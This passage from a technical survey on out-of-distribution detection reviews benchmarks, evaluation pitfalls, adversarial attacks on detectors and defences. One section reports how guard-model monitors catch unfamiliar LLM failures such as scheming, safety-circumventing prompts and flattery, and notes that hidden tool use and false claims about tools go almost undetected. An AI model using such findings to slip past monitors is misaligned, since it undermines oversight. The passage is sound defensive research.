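Assuming too high a share preserves the guarantee, provided unknown dishes tend to score lower than known ones, but it can cause many false alarms. Suppose the owners assume 11% when the true share is 10%. One in eleven of the dishes that the calculation counts as unknown is then really a known dish. A perfect detector, which rejects every unknown dish and no known one, would appear to catch only 91% of unknown dishes. To bring the estimate up to 95%, the owners would have to reject 45% of known dishes, even with a perfect score and unlimited data. In the experiments, where limited samples made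 the effect less clear, overestimates of up to one point raised detection by at most 4.7 points and false alarms by as much as 24.6.

The two samples alone do not determine α, because any group of ordinary dishes could count as part of the unknown class. Estimators of α must therefore assume that the unknown inputs are sufficiently distinct. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues compared nine estimators and used five to set thresholds. Four of the five gave reasonable results on most datasets with enough data, but one consistently overestimated α and caused many false alarms. None of the estimators guarantees an upper limit on α, so the proof applies only if the owners know such a limit from another source.

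The owners could instead label a random sample of uploads. If 10% of uploads show unknown dishes, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 100 of them. The owners could estimate α from this sample only to within about two points, which is too imprecise for the contaminated-sample method. But they could run the detector directly on the 100 unknown dishes and estimate a 95% detection rate with a standard error of about two points, half that of the indirect estimate from 10,000 unlabelled uploads. The contaminated-sample method is therefore most useful where people can't read or label the inputs, as on a private messaging service, and α is known from another source.

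The team considers a stable distribution of unknown inputs a reasonable assumption for surveys of freshwater insects, but not for an adversary.

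## Testing under distribution shift

A classifier's owners rarely have a labelled sample of the OOD photographs that customers will send, so they can't count missed detections directly. Researchers have the same difficulty and use other datasets as substitutes. Their results hold for those datasets, but it is much less clear what they imply for images from other sources.

### The OpenOOD protocol

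Many researchers now run this test with OpenOOD v1.5, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. With ImageNet as the ID data, it has five steps:

1. Take a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million training images. The benchmark leaves this training set unchanged, so researchers can test published networks directly.
2. Divide ImageNet's 50,000 validation images into 45,000 for the test and 5,000 for tuning.
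3. Tune the detector's settings on those 5,000 images and on 1,763 OOD images from OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs. Keep the settings with the highest AUROC.
4. Score the ID test images and the images in five OOD test sets, and compute an AUROC for each set.
5. Average the AUROCs over the near-OOD sets and, separately, over the far-OOD sets.

| ID data | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets |
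|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, scenes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, scenes |
| ImageNet | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O |

SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from 980 classes of ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that includes ImageNet's thousand classes. NINCO contains 5,879 images that its makers checked by hand.

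Developers who train with outliers get a further set of OOD images. No class in this set or in the tuning images may appear in the OOD test sets. In the benchmark's first version, the outliers could share classes with the test sets, so a detector could learn the classes it would later have to reject.

Zhang and colleagues count OOD images as the positive class, so their definition of FPR95 is the reverse of the one used here. This does not affect their AUROC figures.

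### From far to near, and from standard to full-spectrum

The full-spectrum test uses the same OOD sets but adds covariate-shifted images to the ID test set. For ImageNet, these are 10,000 corrupted images from ImageNet-C, the renderings (such as drawings and sculptures) in ImageNet-R, and the newly collected photographs in ImageNet-V2. The detector should accept all these images because they show known classes.

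The table gives AUROCs for a standard ImageNet ResNet-50. GradNorm computes its score from gradients, and SHE compares an input's features with a stored pattern for the predicted class.

| Detector | Far-OOD | Near-OOD | Far-OOD, full-spectrum | Near-OOD, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 85.2% | 76.0% | 72.3% | 60.8% |
| GradNorm | 90.3% | 73.0% | 83.5% | 62.7% |
| SHE | 90.9% | 73.8% | 83.0% | 61.2% |

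All three detectors score 9 to 17 points lower on near-OOD sets than on far-OOD sets, and their near-OOD scores drop another 10 to 15 points in the full-spectrum test. GradNorm and SHE do better than the baseline on far-OOD images but worse on standard near-OOD images. Of the methods Zhang and colleagues tested, MOS, which arranges the classes in a two-level hierarchy, lost the least in the full-spectrum test, where its near-OOD AUROC fell from 72.9% to 66.2%.

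The gap between far-OOD and near-OOD results on ImageNet comes partly from how the benchmark defines the two groups. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD sets by content. Near-OOD sets show objects, as CIFAR does, and far-OOD sets show digits, textures or scenes. ImageNet's classes are too varied for that, so the team sorted its OOD sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. With the content-based grouping on CIFAR-100, the softmax baseline did slightly better on near-OOD sets (80.3%) than on far-OOD sets (77.8%).

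The full-spectrum averages also understate how poorly detectors handle the shifted images. Shifted images make up 50,000 of the 95,000 on the ID side, including 30,000 from ImageNet-R and 10,000 from ImageNet-V2. An AUROC against a mixed ID set is the average of the AUROCs against its parts, weighted by their size. Since the baseline falls from 76.0% to 60.8%, its AUROC on the shifted images alone must be about 47%. This means it scores a shifted image of a known class below an image of a new class slightly more than half the time.

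Whether this is a fault depends on what the detector is meant to reject. The classifier labels 76.2% of the ordinary test images correctly but only 54.4% of the full-spectrum ID images, so the full-spectrum score is a poor basis for choosing a detector meant to reject the classifier's mistakes.

Some researchers instead treat the same images as inputs that a detector should reject. *MM++* (2026) uses ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2 as near-OOD sets and NINCO as a far-OOD set. A detector that gives low scores to drawings of dogs would do better in this evaluation and worse in the full-spectrum test. Readers who compare "near-OOD" results from two papers need to check which datasets each paper includes under that label.

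### The best scores in 2026

Zhang and colleagues recorded their highest near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet, 82.2%, by applying ASH to a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which blends several distorted versions of each training image. The same combination reached 96.1% on far-OOD sets.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, tested 11 detectors that need no OOD data and averaged each one's results over 11 ImageNet networks. Their own score, VarRatio, compares an input's Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class with the variance of its distances to all classes. It did best, with 82.0% on near-OOD sets and 93.8% on far-OOD sets, but its FPR95 was still 60.4% on near-OOD sets and 29.5% on far-OOD sets.

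Individual networks can do much better than those averages. Lee and Kang fitted a linear score on some OOD datasets and tested it on others. Its average AUROC over the five ImageNet sets was 96.0% on a ConvNeXtV2-B and 86.7% on a ResNet-18.

Newer test sets are harder. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) combined eight networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet with 21 post-hoc detectors. The best combination had an FPR95 of 64.4% on their new set of OOD images. They also tested vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes, and no combination of any kind had an FPR95 below 51%. For EVA02-L, a strong recent network, the best FPR95 on the new set was 3.8 times the best on NINCO, so the NINCO figure was roughly 17 to 21%.

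Strong networks can also have trained on the classes that a benchmark treats as out-of-distribution, a problem the benchmark's designers avoided when they tested a ResNet-50. EVA02-L's developers trained it on ImageNet-21K labels before fine-tuning it on ImageNet. SSB-hard takes its classes from ImageNet-21K, so the network saw them in training even though they aren't among its final labels. A good result on SSB-hard therefore doesn't show that the detector would recognise a class that the network has never seen.

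### Known classes among the OOD images

An OOD test set can contain objects from the classifier's own classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023, *In or Out?*) inspected the OOD sets commonly paired with ImageNet and found that in some, more than half of the images showed an object from an ImageNet class. They built NINCO as a replacement without such images.

Contamination limits the results of even a perfect detector. Suppose half of the "OOD" images are actually ID images. The detector should accept these, and they score higher than a random ID test image half the time. Barring chance or error, its AUROC is therefore at most 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50%, or 75%. Its FPR95 is at least 47.5%, because a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images also accepts 95% of the mislabelled half. A worse detector could appear better by wrongly rejecting some known objects.

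The same image can also appear in both the in-distribution and OOD data. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, found a photograph of an igloo in both ImageNet's validation set and Places, a scene dataset that many papers use as far-OOD data. Zhang and colleagues removed images showing CIFAR classes, 1,305 from their version of Places and 1,203 from Tiny ImageNet.

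The ID test set can also be contaminated, and Rozumnyi and colleagues built a benchmark from such errors. A recent project had relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a class. Two annotators examined each of these independently, using reverse image search, a description from a multimodal language model, and examples of similar ImageNet classes. A third annotator joined them when they disagreed. The annotators found that 962 images did show an ImageNet class, 980 were ambiguous, and 655 showed something outside ImageNet's classes, such as a Denison barb, a freshwater fish originally labelled as an electric ray.

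Those 655 images are 1.3% of the validation set, so a detector that correctly rejected all of them would use up 1.3 of the five percentage points of false alarms that FPR95 allows. They make a difficult test set because the people building ImageNet mistook each one for one of its classes, and more than half show a close relative of the labelled class, such as another breed. The training images went through a similar process, so the network may well have learned from the same mistakes. The high error rates therefore apply to an especially hard kind of OOD input, which may be rare in practice.

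### New classes or a new source

As Dietterich objected, images from separate datasets differ in their overall statistics as well as their classes, so a detector can tell the datasets apart without recognising that anything in the images is new. Zhang and colleagues excluded two once-popular OOD sets because visible artefacts made detection trivial. They also included a dataset from the same source as the ID data in every near-OOD group. For instance, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from one collection of tiny web images.

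Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built ImageNet-OOD from hand-picked ImageNet-21K classes to isolate the effect of new classes. The newer detectors had little advantage over the softmax baseline on this dataset. Much of the progress on older benchmarks may therefore have been in detecting a change in the source of the images.

Rozumnyi and colleagues point out that the images in NINCO and ImageNet-OOD still come from outside the collection used for the ID test images, so a detector could use the difference in source as a clue. Their own 655 images come from the same source as the ID images, which removes this clue, but its removal can't explain all of the extra difficulty.

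Testing the dish classifier on photographs of new dishes from a recipe website would confuse the effect of new dishes with the effect of different photography. Restaurant customers take dim pictures from above, while food photographers use good lighting, so a detector could get a high AUROC by responding to the light. Photographs of new dishes taken by the same customers would be a much better test.

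### Rankings that change with the ID data

A detector that does well with one set of ID data may do badly with another. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, ASH was the best post-hoc detector on ImageNet, with AUROCs of 78.2% on near-OOD sets and 95.7% on far-OOD sets. On CIFAR-10, its AUROCs were 75.3% and 78.5%, both more than ten points below the softmax baseline. The nearest-neighbour score beat the baseline on CIFAR-10, but its near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet was 71.1%, five points below the baseline.

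De la Jara and colleagues studied such reversals with 17 ID datasets and seven detectors. They used CLIP, a vision-language model, as the classifier without training it on any of the datasets. CLIP's logits are similarities between an image and the class names. The table gives FPR95 for four of the detectors. MCM applies softmax to the similarities, MaxLogit takes the largest similarity, and NegLabel also compares the image with thousands of words that don't name a known class.

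| ID data | MCM | MaxLogit | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 61% | 75% | 96% | 47% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83% | 65% | 39% | 89% |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 10% | 6% | 3% | 3% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 23% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 98% | 61% | 0% | 38% |
| Handwritten digits | 32% | 24% | 0% | 70% |

The four detectors rank in the opposite order on CIFAR-100 from their order on ImageNet. Developers who picked NegLabel because it ranked first on ImageNet would have chosen the worst of the four for CIFAR-100.

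De la Jara and colleagues attribute the reversals to two properties of the similarities. The "level" is how strongly an image matches its best class name, and the "sharpness" is how far that match exceeds its other matches. MCM measures only sharpness. This is informative for ordinary ImageNet photographs, which match one of a thousand names far better than the rest. Even ID satellite images match no class name sharply, and MCM then accepts nearly every OOD image. For birds, the level separates ID from OOD almost perfectly, but MCM does not use it.

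Each of the seven detectors had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one ID dataset, partly because of the study's design. For most ID datasets, the OOD images came from a shared pool that could include some of the same classes, so some apparent missed detections were not mistakes. ImageNet, its 200-class version, the two CIFAR datasets and the handwritten digits had their own OOD sets. On these five datasets, MaxLogit and a variant of MCM stayed at or below 75%, while the other five detectors each still exceeded 80% on at least one.

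Based on this explanation, De la Jara and colleagues proposed a new score. They converted a detector's score, the level and the sharpness into percentiles of the ID data, and took the lowest of the three. On the five datasets with their own OOD sets, this cut the average FPR95 of MCM from 42.6% to 30.5%. It also reduced the gap between the best and worst of five detectors from 29.9 points to 3.3. But when they transferred the new score for MCM to two other vision-language models, FPR95 got worse in five of ten comparisons.

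### Features the detector overlooks

One OOD input can be much easier to detect than another that seems equally foreign to a person. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained a network to tell malignant from benign skin lesions, using only images without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. They then tested detectors on images that contained ink or charts. The Mahalanobis score had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink. Red is closer to the lesions' colour, so the ink that looked more like the object of interest was easier to detect.

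The effect takes its name from an experiment in which people counted basketball passes between players in white shirts and often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit. Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detection methods on skin images and found that most did worse when a mark's colour was unlike that of a lesion. AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 points for methods that use the network's hidden layers and 1.5 points for those that use its last layers or output. However, on colour charts, several hidden-layer methods exceeded 90% whether or not the colour was similar to a lesion's, while no method in the second group exceeded 77%.

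Differences between the images with red and black marks might have produced this result, so Anthony and colleagues digitally recoloured the charts. Detection again tended to be worse for colours unlike those of the lesions. They also tested a network trained to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright on chest X-rays, by adding a small square to each test image as the foreign feature. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC fell by an average of 6.3 points as the square went from bright to dark. After they darkened the hearts in the training images and retrained the network, dark squares became easier to detect than bright ones.

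A likely cause is that the Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to directions in which the training features vary a lot. In the skin network, changing a mark's colour tended to shift the features along such directions. Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour reduced the gap for several methods, but finding those directions required examples of the foreign marks.

The ink lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20 points on images with purple marks and by 9 on those with black marks. A test set with mostly red marks would have made the detector look safer than it was. The owners of the dish classifier could make the same error by testing with only red and brown stickers on the packaging.

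### Recognising the dataset instead of novelty

Researchers fit part of many detectors to OOD data, from a single constant to a complete classifier. They usually test the fit on new images from the same OOD dataset. This test shows whether a detector has memorised individual images, but not whether it has learned to recognise the dataset.

If the owners fit a detector with selfies, and the network's features place selfies near pizzas, the detector may learn to reject unusual inputs near the pizza class. It will catch new selfies but may miss photographs of pets whose features lie near those of stews.

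Lee and Kang measured how much of a reported result depends on this. They split the ID test images into halves A and B, and every OOD dataset t into halves t₁ and t₂. They then compared two protocols:

within-dataset: fit on A and t₁, test on B and t₂

held-out-dataset: fit on A and the first halves of all the other OOD datasets, test on B and t₂

Both protocols use the same test images, so the difference in AUROC comes from having seen the OOD dataset. Lee and Kang call the average difference "inflation". They measured it for increasingly flexible fits on 11 ImageNet networks and six kinds of network trained on CIFAR-100. The 13 measurements in the table are summary quantities such as the nearest distance and the energy.

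| What is fitted to OOD data | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (VarRatio) | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| one constant | 89.9% | 89.4% | 82.3% | 80.8% |
| a linear score on 13 measurements | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| a linear score on all features | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |
| a neural network on all features | 99.1% | 91.4% | 94.2% | 74.5% |

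On ImageNet, the linear score on all features beats VarRatio by 9.8 points when tested on an OOD dataset used to fit it, but by only 2.5 points on a new one. On CIFAR-100, it beats VarRatio by 13.7 points on a dataset used for fitting but falls 6.1 points behind on a new one, so developers would have done better to use VarRatio, which needs no fitting.

The difference is larger at a fixed threshold. The same linear score had an FPR95 of 5.0% on ImageNet under the within-dataset protocol and 35.3% under the held-out one. Developers relying on the within-dataset result would expect to miss about 50 of every 1,000 OOD images but would miss about 353. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 rose from 26.2% to 79.8%.

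Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain these results. When Lee and Kang kept the 13 measurements but increased the number of fitted parameters from 13 to about 540,000, the inflation rose by only 1.6 points and the held-out AUROC hardly changed.

The inflation depended mainly on whether the fit had information about which class an input was close to. To show this, Lee and Kang computed each input's distances to all the class means. They fitted one linear score to the distances in class order and another to the same distances sorted by size, which hides the class each distance belongs to. Inflation was 8.3 points with unsorted distances and 3.1 with sorted ones on ImageNet, and 16.8 and 6.8 on CIFAR-100. The unsorted version was worse on all 17 networks.

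For linear scores, there is a formula for the inflation. Let Δ be the displacement of an OOD dataset's average features from the ID average, in units that allow for how much the features vary in each direction. Let θ be the angle between Δ and the average displacement of the other OOD datasets. The best within-dataset fit separates the two groups by ‖Δ‖ standard deviations, and the best held-out fit by ‖Δ‖ cos θ. The loss is therefore

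‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ)

If ‖Δ‖ is 3 and the scores are normally distributed, the within-dataset AUROC is 98.3%. A cos θ of 0.9 reduces the separation to 2.7 and the AUROC to 97.2%, while a cos θ of 0.4 reduces them to 1.2 and 80.2%. In Lee and Kang's measurements, cos θ averaged 0.91 for fits that couldn't identify the class and 0.42 for those that could. The formula assumes that ID and OOD features vary in the same way, but its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured inflation.

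Developers can still tune one constant in the usual way. When Lee and Kang chose it on OpenOOD's validation dataset, the inflation was −0.02 points on ImageNet and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. The table shows some inflation for this constant because there they chose it on the test dataset itself. The result is limited because the validation images in both benchmarks come from the same collection as one of the test sets, and because it covers only one constant, while some activation-shaping detectors have as many as seven settings.

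Mondal and colleagues propose leaving out known classes, which would remove the need for OOD data. Lee and Kang tried this to choose their constant on CIFAR-100. The chosen value varied by a factor of ten depending on which classes they left out, and the resulting detector did worse than VarRatio.

Outlier exposure shows a similar dependence in Zhang and colleagues' results, even though the training outliers and test sets share no classes. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, it had the best near-OOD AUROC of any method, 88.3%. Its outliers came from ImageNet, as did one of the two near-OOD sets, Tiny ImageNet. On the far-OOD sets, which look quite different, its AUROC was 81.4%, lower than that of several methods that use no outliers.

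### A test on conversations with language models

The same questions arise for text classifiers such as guard models, which developers of language models often use to label conversations as safe or unsafe. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested whether OOD detectors could help a guard model catch kinds of unsafe behaviour that were missing from its training data. Existing guard models were trained on so many of these that it is hard to find a new one, so the researchers trained their own on about 85,000 conversations that excluded seven kinds of unsafe behaviour, which they used as test sets.

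Of the four types of OOD detector tested, two helped the guard model most on average. One uses the Mahalanobis distance between the guard model's internal features for a conversation and those for safe training conversations. The other uses perplexity, which is higher when a language model trained on safe conversations assigns lower probability to a text. A multiple of the OOD score was added to the guard model's score. The multiple was the largest that didn't reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, and it was chosen without data from the seven test sets. The threshold allowed 1% false alarms on safe conversations like those in training.

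| Unsafe conversations | Guard model alone | With both OOD detectors |
|---|---|---|
| of the kinds seen in training | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| prompts that circumvent safety training | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| false claims about missing tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

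Feng and colleagues report that average recall, the share of unsafe conversations caught, rose from 38.8% to 44.8% with the Mahalanobis distance and to 45.7% with both detectors. These averages include familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. On the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2% with both detectors. The gain was uneven, and three kinds of failure remained almost undetected. Adding detectors was more efficient than making the guard model larger. In one family of models, the best combination with 1.5 billion parameters matched or beat a guard model about twenty times its size that had no OOD detector.

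They also tested harmless conversations translated into Swahili, a text counterpart of the full-spectrum test. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but with the Mahalanobis distance it flagged 98.4%. If a tenth of a service's harmless conversations were in Swahili, its overall false alarm rate would be about 10.7% instead of 1%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the distance reduced the share flagged to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%. Developers who have noticed a source of false alarms like this one can thus remove most of them by adding a few examples.

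### What a few OOD datasets can support

A test set with thousands of images gives a precise estimate of how many images from that source a detector will miss. For estimating performance on other sources, the sample size is the number of datasets, so adding images from the same source doesn't help. ImageNet's benchmark has five OOD datasets. If the next source of OOD images were exchangeable with them, it would have a 1/6 probability of being harder than all five. To reduce that probability to 5%, researchers would need 19 datasets.

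Even this calculation is optimistic, because OOD datasets aren't a random sample of the inputs a service will receive. Researchers choose them because they are public, share no classes with the ID data, or are known to be difficult. The impossibility results of Fang and colleagues would still apply to a statement about all possible OOD inputs, however many datasets the test included.

Averages make the evidence look more uniform than it is. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a method with large gains on ImageNet's far-OOD sets, especially textures, but a consistent loss on SSB-hard that a single average could hide. Results also depend on how the average is computed. Lee and Kang found that averaging within the near and far groups first, instead of weighting all datasets equally, changed CIFAR-100 results by more than a point, which is as large as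 the gap between many competing methods.

Results on several datasets support ranking one detector above another, for the same network and ID data, if it does better on nearly all of the datasets. A single relevant dataset on which a detector fails is enough to refute a claim that it works in general. De la Jara and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result alongside the average, and repeating the test whenever the ID data or the model changes.

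The owners of the dish classifier can improve on public datasets by grouping their test inputs by the sources they expect. They could collect customers' selfies and their photographs of menus, pets and new dishes, and keep at least one of these groups out of all fitting and tuning. Photographs of known dishes taken with a new phone would be another group, counted as ID or OOD depending on what the owners want the detector to reject. If the detector catches 95% of selfies, menus and pets but 40% of new dishes, the owners should plan for the 40% detection rate when restaurants change their menus.

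## Testing and defending against an adversary

A spammer who adapts to the detector will change the advertisements, so the owners can't test the detector on a fixed sample from last month. Instead, for each test image, they have to search for the permitted change that harms the detector most and record the altered image's score in place of the original's.

### The worst score found

The test has five steps:

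1. State the threat model. In most published tests, the attacker knows every weight in the network, wants a wrong verdict from the detector, and may change each colour value by at most ε.
2. Freeze the detector, including its threshold.
3. Draw ID and OOD test images at random, as in the shift setting.
4. For each image, search within the budget for the version with the most harmful score.
5. Compute false alarms, missed detections and AUROC from these versions, and report them alongside the budget and the results on unaltered images.

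The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It changes the image in many small steps, each meant to move the score in the direction the attacker wants. If a step takes the image outside the budget, PGD brings it back within the budget before the next step.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) explain in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection in Neural Networks* that nobody can check every permitted change to an input, so an attack gives only a lower bound on a detector's error. The measured robustness is therefore an upper bound on the real one. Suppose a detector rejects all 1,000 selfies in a test set, and a search finds disguises that get 400 of them past it. The other 600 may have disguises that the search missed, so the detector's true success rate against this attacker is at most 60%.

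A weak attack can make a poor detector look good. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) write in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* that only a handful of the hundreds of proposed defences against small perturbations have lived up to their claims. They propose a test for spotting attacks too weak to be informative.

### Lowering ID scores and raising OOD scores

A restaurant that wants the service to refuse a rival's photographs has to lower the scores of ID images. A spammer has to raise the score of an OOD image. With s as the detection score and δ as the change to the image, the two searches are:

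ID input x: minimise s(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

OOD input x: maximise s(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The symbol ‖δ‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single colour value.

In the earlier example, three ID inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, two OOD inputs score 0.7 and 0.3, and the AUROC is 83%. If an attacker who can move any score by 0.18 lowers only the ID scores, ID inputs score higher in four of the six ID-OOD pairs, and the AUROC falls to 67%. Raising only the OOD scores has the same effect. If the attacker does both, ID inputs score higher in only two pairs, and the AUROC falls to 33%. An AUROC below 50% means that OOD inputs score higher than ID inputs in most pairs.

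Testing a detector against attacks on only ID inputs or only OOD inputs can hide a complete failure against the other kind. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) tested ATOM, a defence designed to protect only OOD inputs. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and a perturbation budget of 8/255, ATOM's AUROC was 72.8% under attacks on the OOD images but 8.9% under attacks on the ID images.

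Some detectors gain robustness to one kind of attack by losing robustness to another. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) compares two methods that alter each image before scoring it. ODIN alters the image to raise its score, and the newer PRO alters it to lower its score. With CIFAR-100 and a budget of 4/255, ODIN did better than the softmax baseline against attacks that raise OOD scores (31.4% against 21.8%) but worse against attacks that lower ID scores (27.8% against 32.4%). Adding PRO to another detector had the opposite effect.

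The attack also has to target the detector. OSAD, a defence that adds noise-removing layers to the network, had an AUROC of 82.7% on unaltered images in Azizmalayeri and colleagues' tests. Altering the ID images to fool the classifier lowered this only to 81.3%, while altering them to fool the detector lowered it to 54.4%. OSAD's developers had tested it only with attacks on the classifier.

### Results up to 2024

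Chen and colleagues showed that very small changes to an image can defeat out-of-distribution detection. On CIFAR-10, ODIN applied to a network trained with outlier exposure had an AUROC of 98.6% and an FPR95 of 4.2% on unaltered images. When an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 1/255, one step on the colour scale, the AUROC fell to 34.3% and the FPR95 rose to 99.0%.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues then tested standard detectors and published defences with a budget eight times as large, which they argue still doesn't change what an image shows. The table gives AUROCs for some of them, averaged over eight OOD datasets, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. HAT is a classifier trained on altered ID images, and OpenMax is a score that adjusts the logits by how unusual they are for each class. ALOE is Chen and colleagues' defence, and ATD is Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own.

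| Detector | Unaltered | ID altered | OOD altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, vision transformer | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| OSAD with OpenMax | 82.7% | 54.4% | 55.4% | 25.1% |
| ALOE with softmax confidence | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| HAT with OpenMax | 82.1% | 61.3% | 64.8% | 41.5% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

When the attack altered both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images, every earlier method scored below 50%, which is worse than chance. The Mahalanobis distance, the best detector on unaltered images, ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. Several methods stayed above 50% when the attack altered only one kind of image. The attack searched for 100 steps against ATD but only 10 against the earlier methods, so a longer search might have lowered their scores further.

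*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 16 post-hoc detectors flag ID images that an attack has altered to fool the classifier, counting these images as OOD. Only the two detectors based on the Mahalanobis distance had even partial success. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, SCALE had an AUROC of 0.2% for images altered with PGD, so it almost always rated an altered image as more in-distribution than an unaltered one.

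GEN, a score based on how evenly the classifier spreads its probability, had an AUROC of 41.8% against the PGD attack and 86.0% against the DeepFool attack on CIFAR-10. A likely reason is that PGD keeps pushing an image towards a wrong class after the label has changed, until the network assigns that class very high confidence. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the label, so it leaves the image close to the boundary between two classes.

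Chen and colleagues had already seen similar behaviour but interpreted it differently. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, their detectors rejected only 4% to 13% of images altered to fool the classifier. They argue that a detector should accept such images because they are still in-distribution. Under the error target, accepting them is a failure because the classifier mislabels them.

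Researchers have repeatedly broken published detectors with attacks adapted to them.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers attack the network while they train it. At each step, they replace the training images with the most harmful versions they can find within the budget, and adjust the weights to handle those. ALOE applies this to outlier exposure:

loss = average over ID examples of max ℓ(f(x + δ), y) + λ · average over outliers of max ℓ(f(x′ + δ), u)

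Each maximum is over changes δ within the budget. As in ordinary outlier exposure, ℓ is the classification loss, u gives every class the same probability, and λ sets the weight of the outliers. The network learns to classify altered dishes correctly and to spread its probability evenly across the classes for altered selfies.

On CIFAR-10, ALOE had an AUROC of 98.3% on unaltered images. With both kinds of image altered, its AUROC was 91.3% at 1/255, 83.3% at 2/255 and 75.5% at 4/255. Classification accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed on CIFAR-10, but it fell from 75.3% to 71.6% on CIFAR-100. ALOE also detected unaltered OOD images less well on CIFAR-100 than ordinary outlier exposure, with an AUROC of 83.7% compared with 87.7%.

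Training against a larger budget seems to lower AUROC on unaltered images more. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained ALOE for a budget of 8/255, its AUROC on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was 84.3%. They used a different network and different outliers, so the budget may not account for the whole difference. Karunanayake and colleagues warn that adding OOD data to adversarial training may further reduce how well a network generalises on ID data.

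Like ordinary outlier exposure, ALOE depends on the choice of training outliers. Chen and colleagues prove that the detector's error under attack is at most the sum of the lowest error any available detector could achieve, the detector's error on ID inputs and training outliers, and half of a divergence between the training outliers and the future OOD inputs. The divergence is small if a detector that beats another on the training outliers also beats or nearly matches it on the future inputs. Developers can't calculate this divergence without examples of those future inputs.

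ATD supplements real outliers with artificial ones. A generator network produces features that resemble those of ID images, and a discriminator network learns to tell ID features from the rest. During training, Azizmalayeri and colleagues alter the ID images and real outliers but not the generated features, because the generator is already trained to fool the discriminator.

Much of ATD's robustness comes from HAT, which supplies its features. Replacing HAT with a standard network lowered the AUROC from 69.3% to 2.9% when both kinds of image were altered. Keeping HAT but not training the discriminator adversarially gave 51.1%. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, ATD's AUROC was 94.3%, 5.2 points below the best undefended detector's. On CIFAR-100, ATD's AUROC was 87.7% on unaltered images and 55.3% when both kinds were altered.

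ATD did much better against an attacker who didn't know its weights. Azizmalayeri and colleagues altered both kinds of image to fool other detectors, then tested ATD on them. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was between 86.5% and 92.8%, depending on which detector the images were altered to fool. These figures are relevant only if the attacker can neither obtain the detector nor learn from its decisions, and the dish app's spammer can at least see which pictures the app accepts.

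### Smoothing

Owners who can't retrain the classifier can smooth its detection score. ROSS, a method by Stoica and colleagues, makes 25 copies of each image, adds random noise to each copy, computes an existing detection score for each, and takes the median. An attacker can move the median past a given value only by getting at least half the scores past it, and can't predict the noise added to each copy. But all 25 copies contain the attacker's alteration, so a large enough alteration can still shift their scores together.

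ROSS also uses the spread of the scores. Stoica and colleagues expect small changes to affect the scores of ID images less than those of OOD images. They measure the spread by the median absolute deviation d, the median distance of the 25 scores from m. A small spread earns a bonus, but only if m exceeds a cut-off t, which 95% of held-out ID images reach:

S = min(t, m) + max(0, m − t) · (1 + λ/d)

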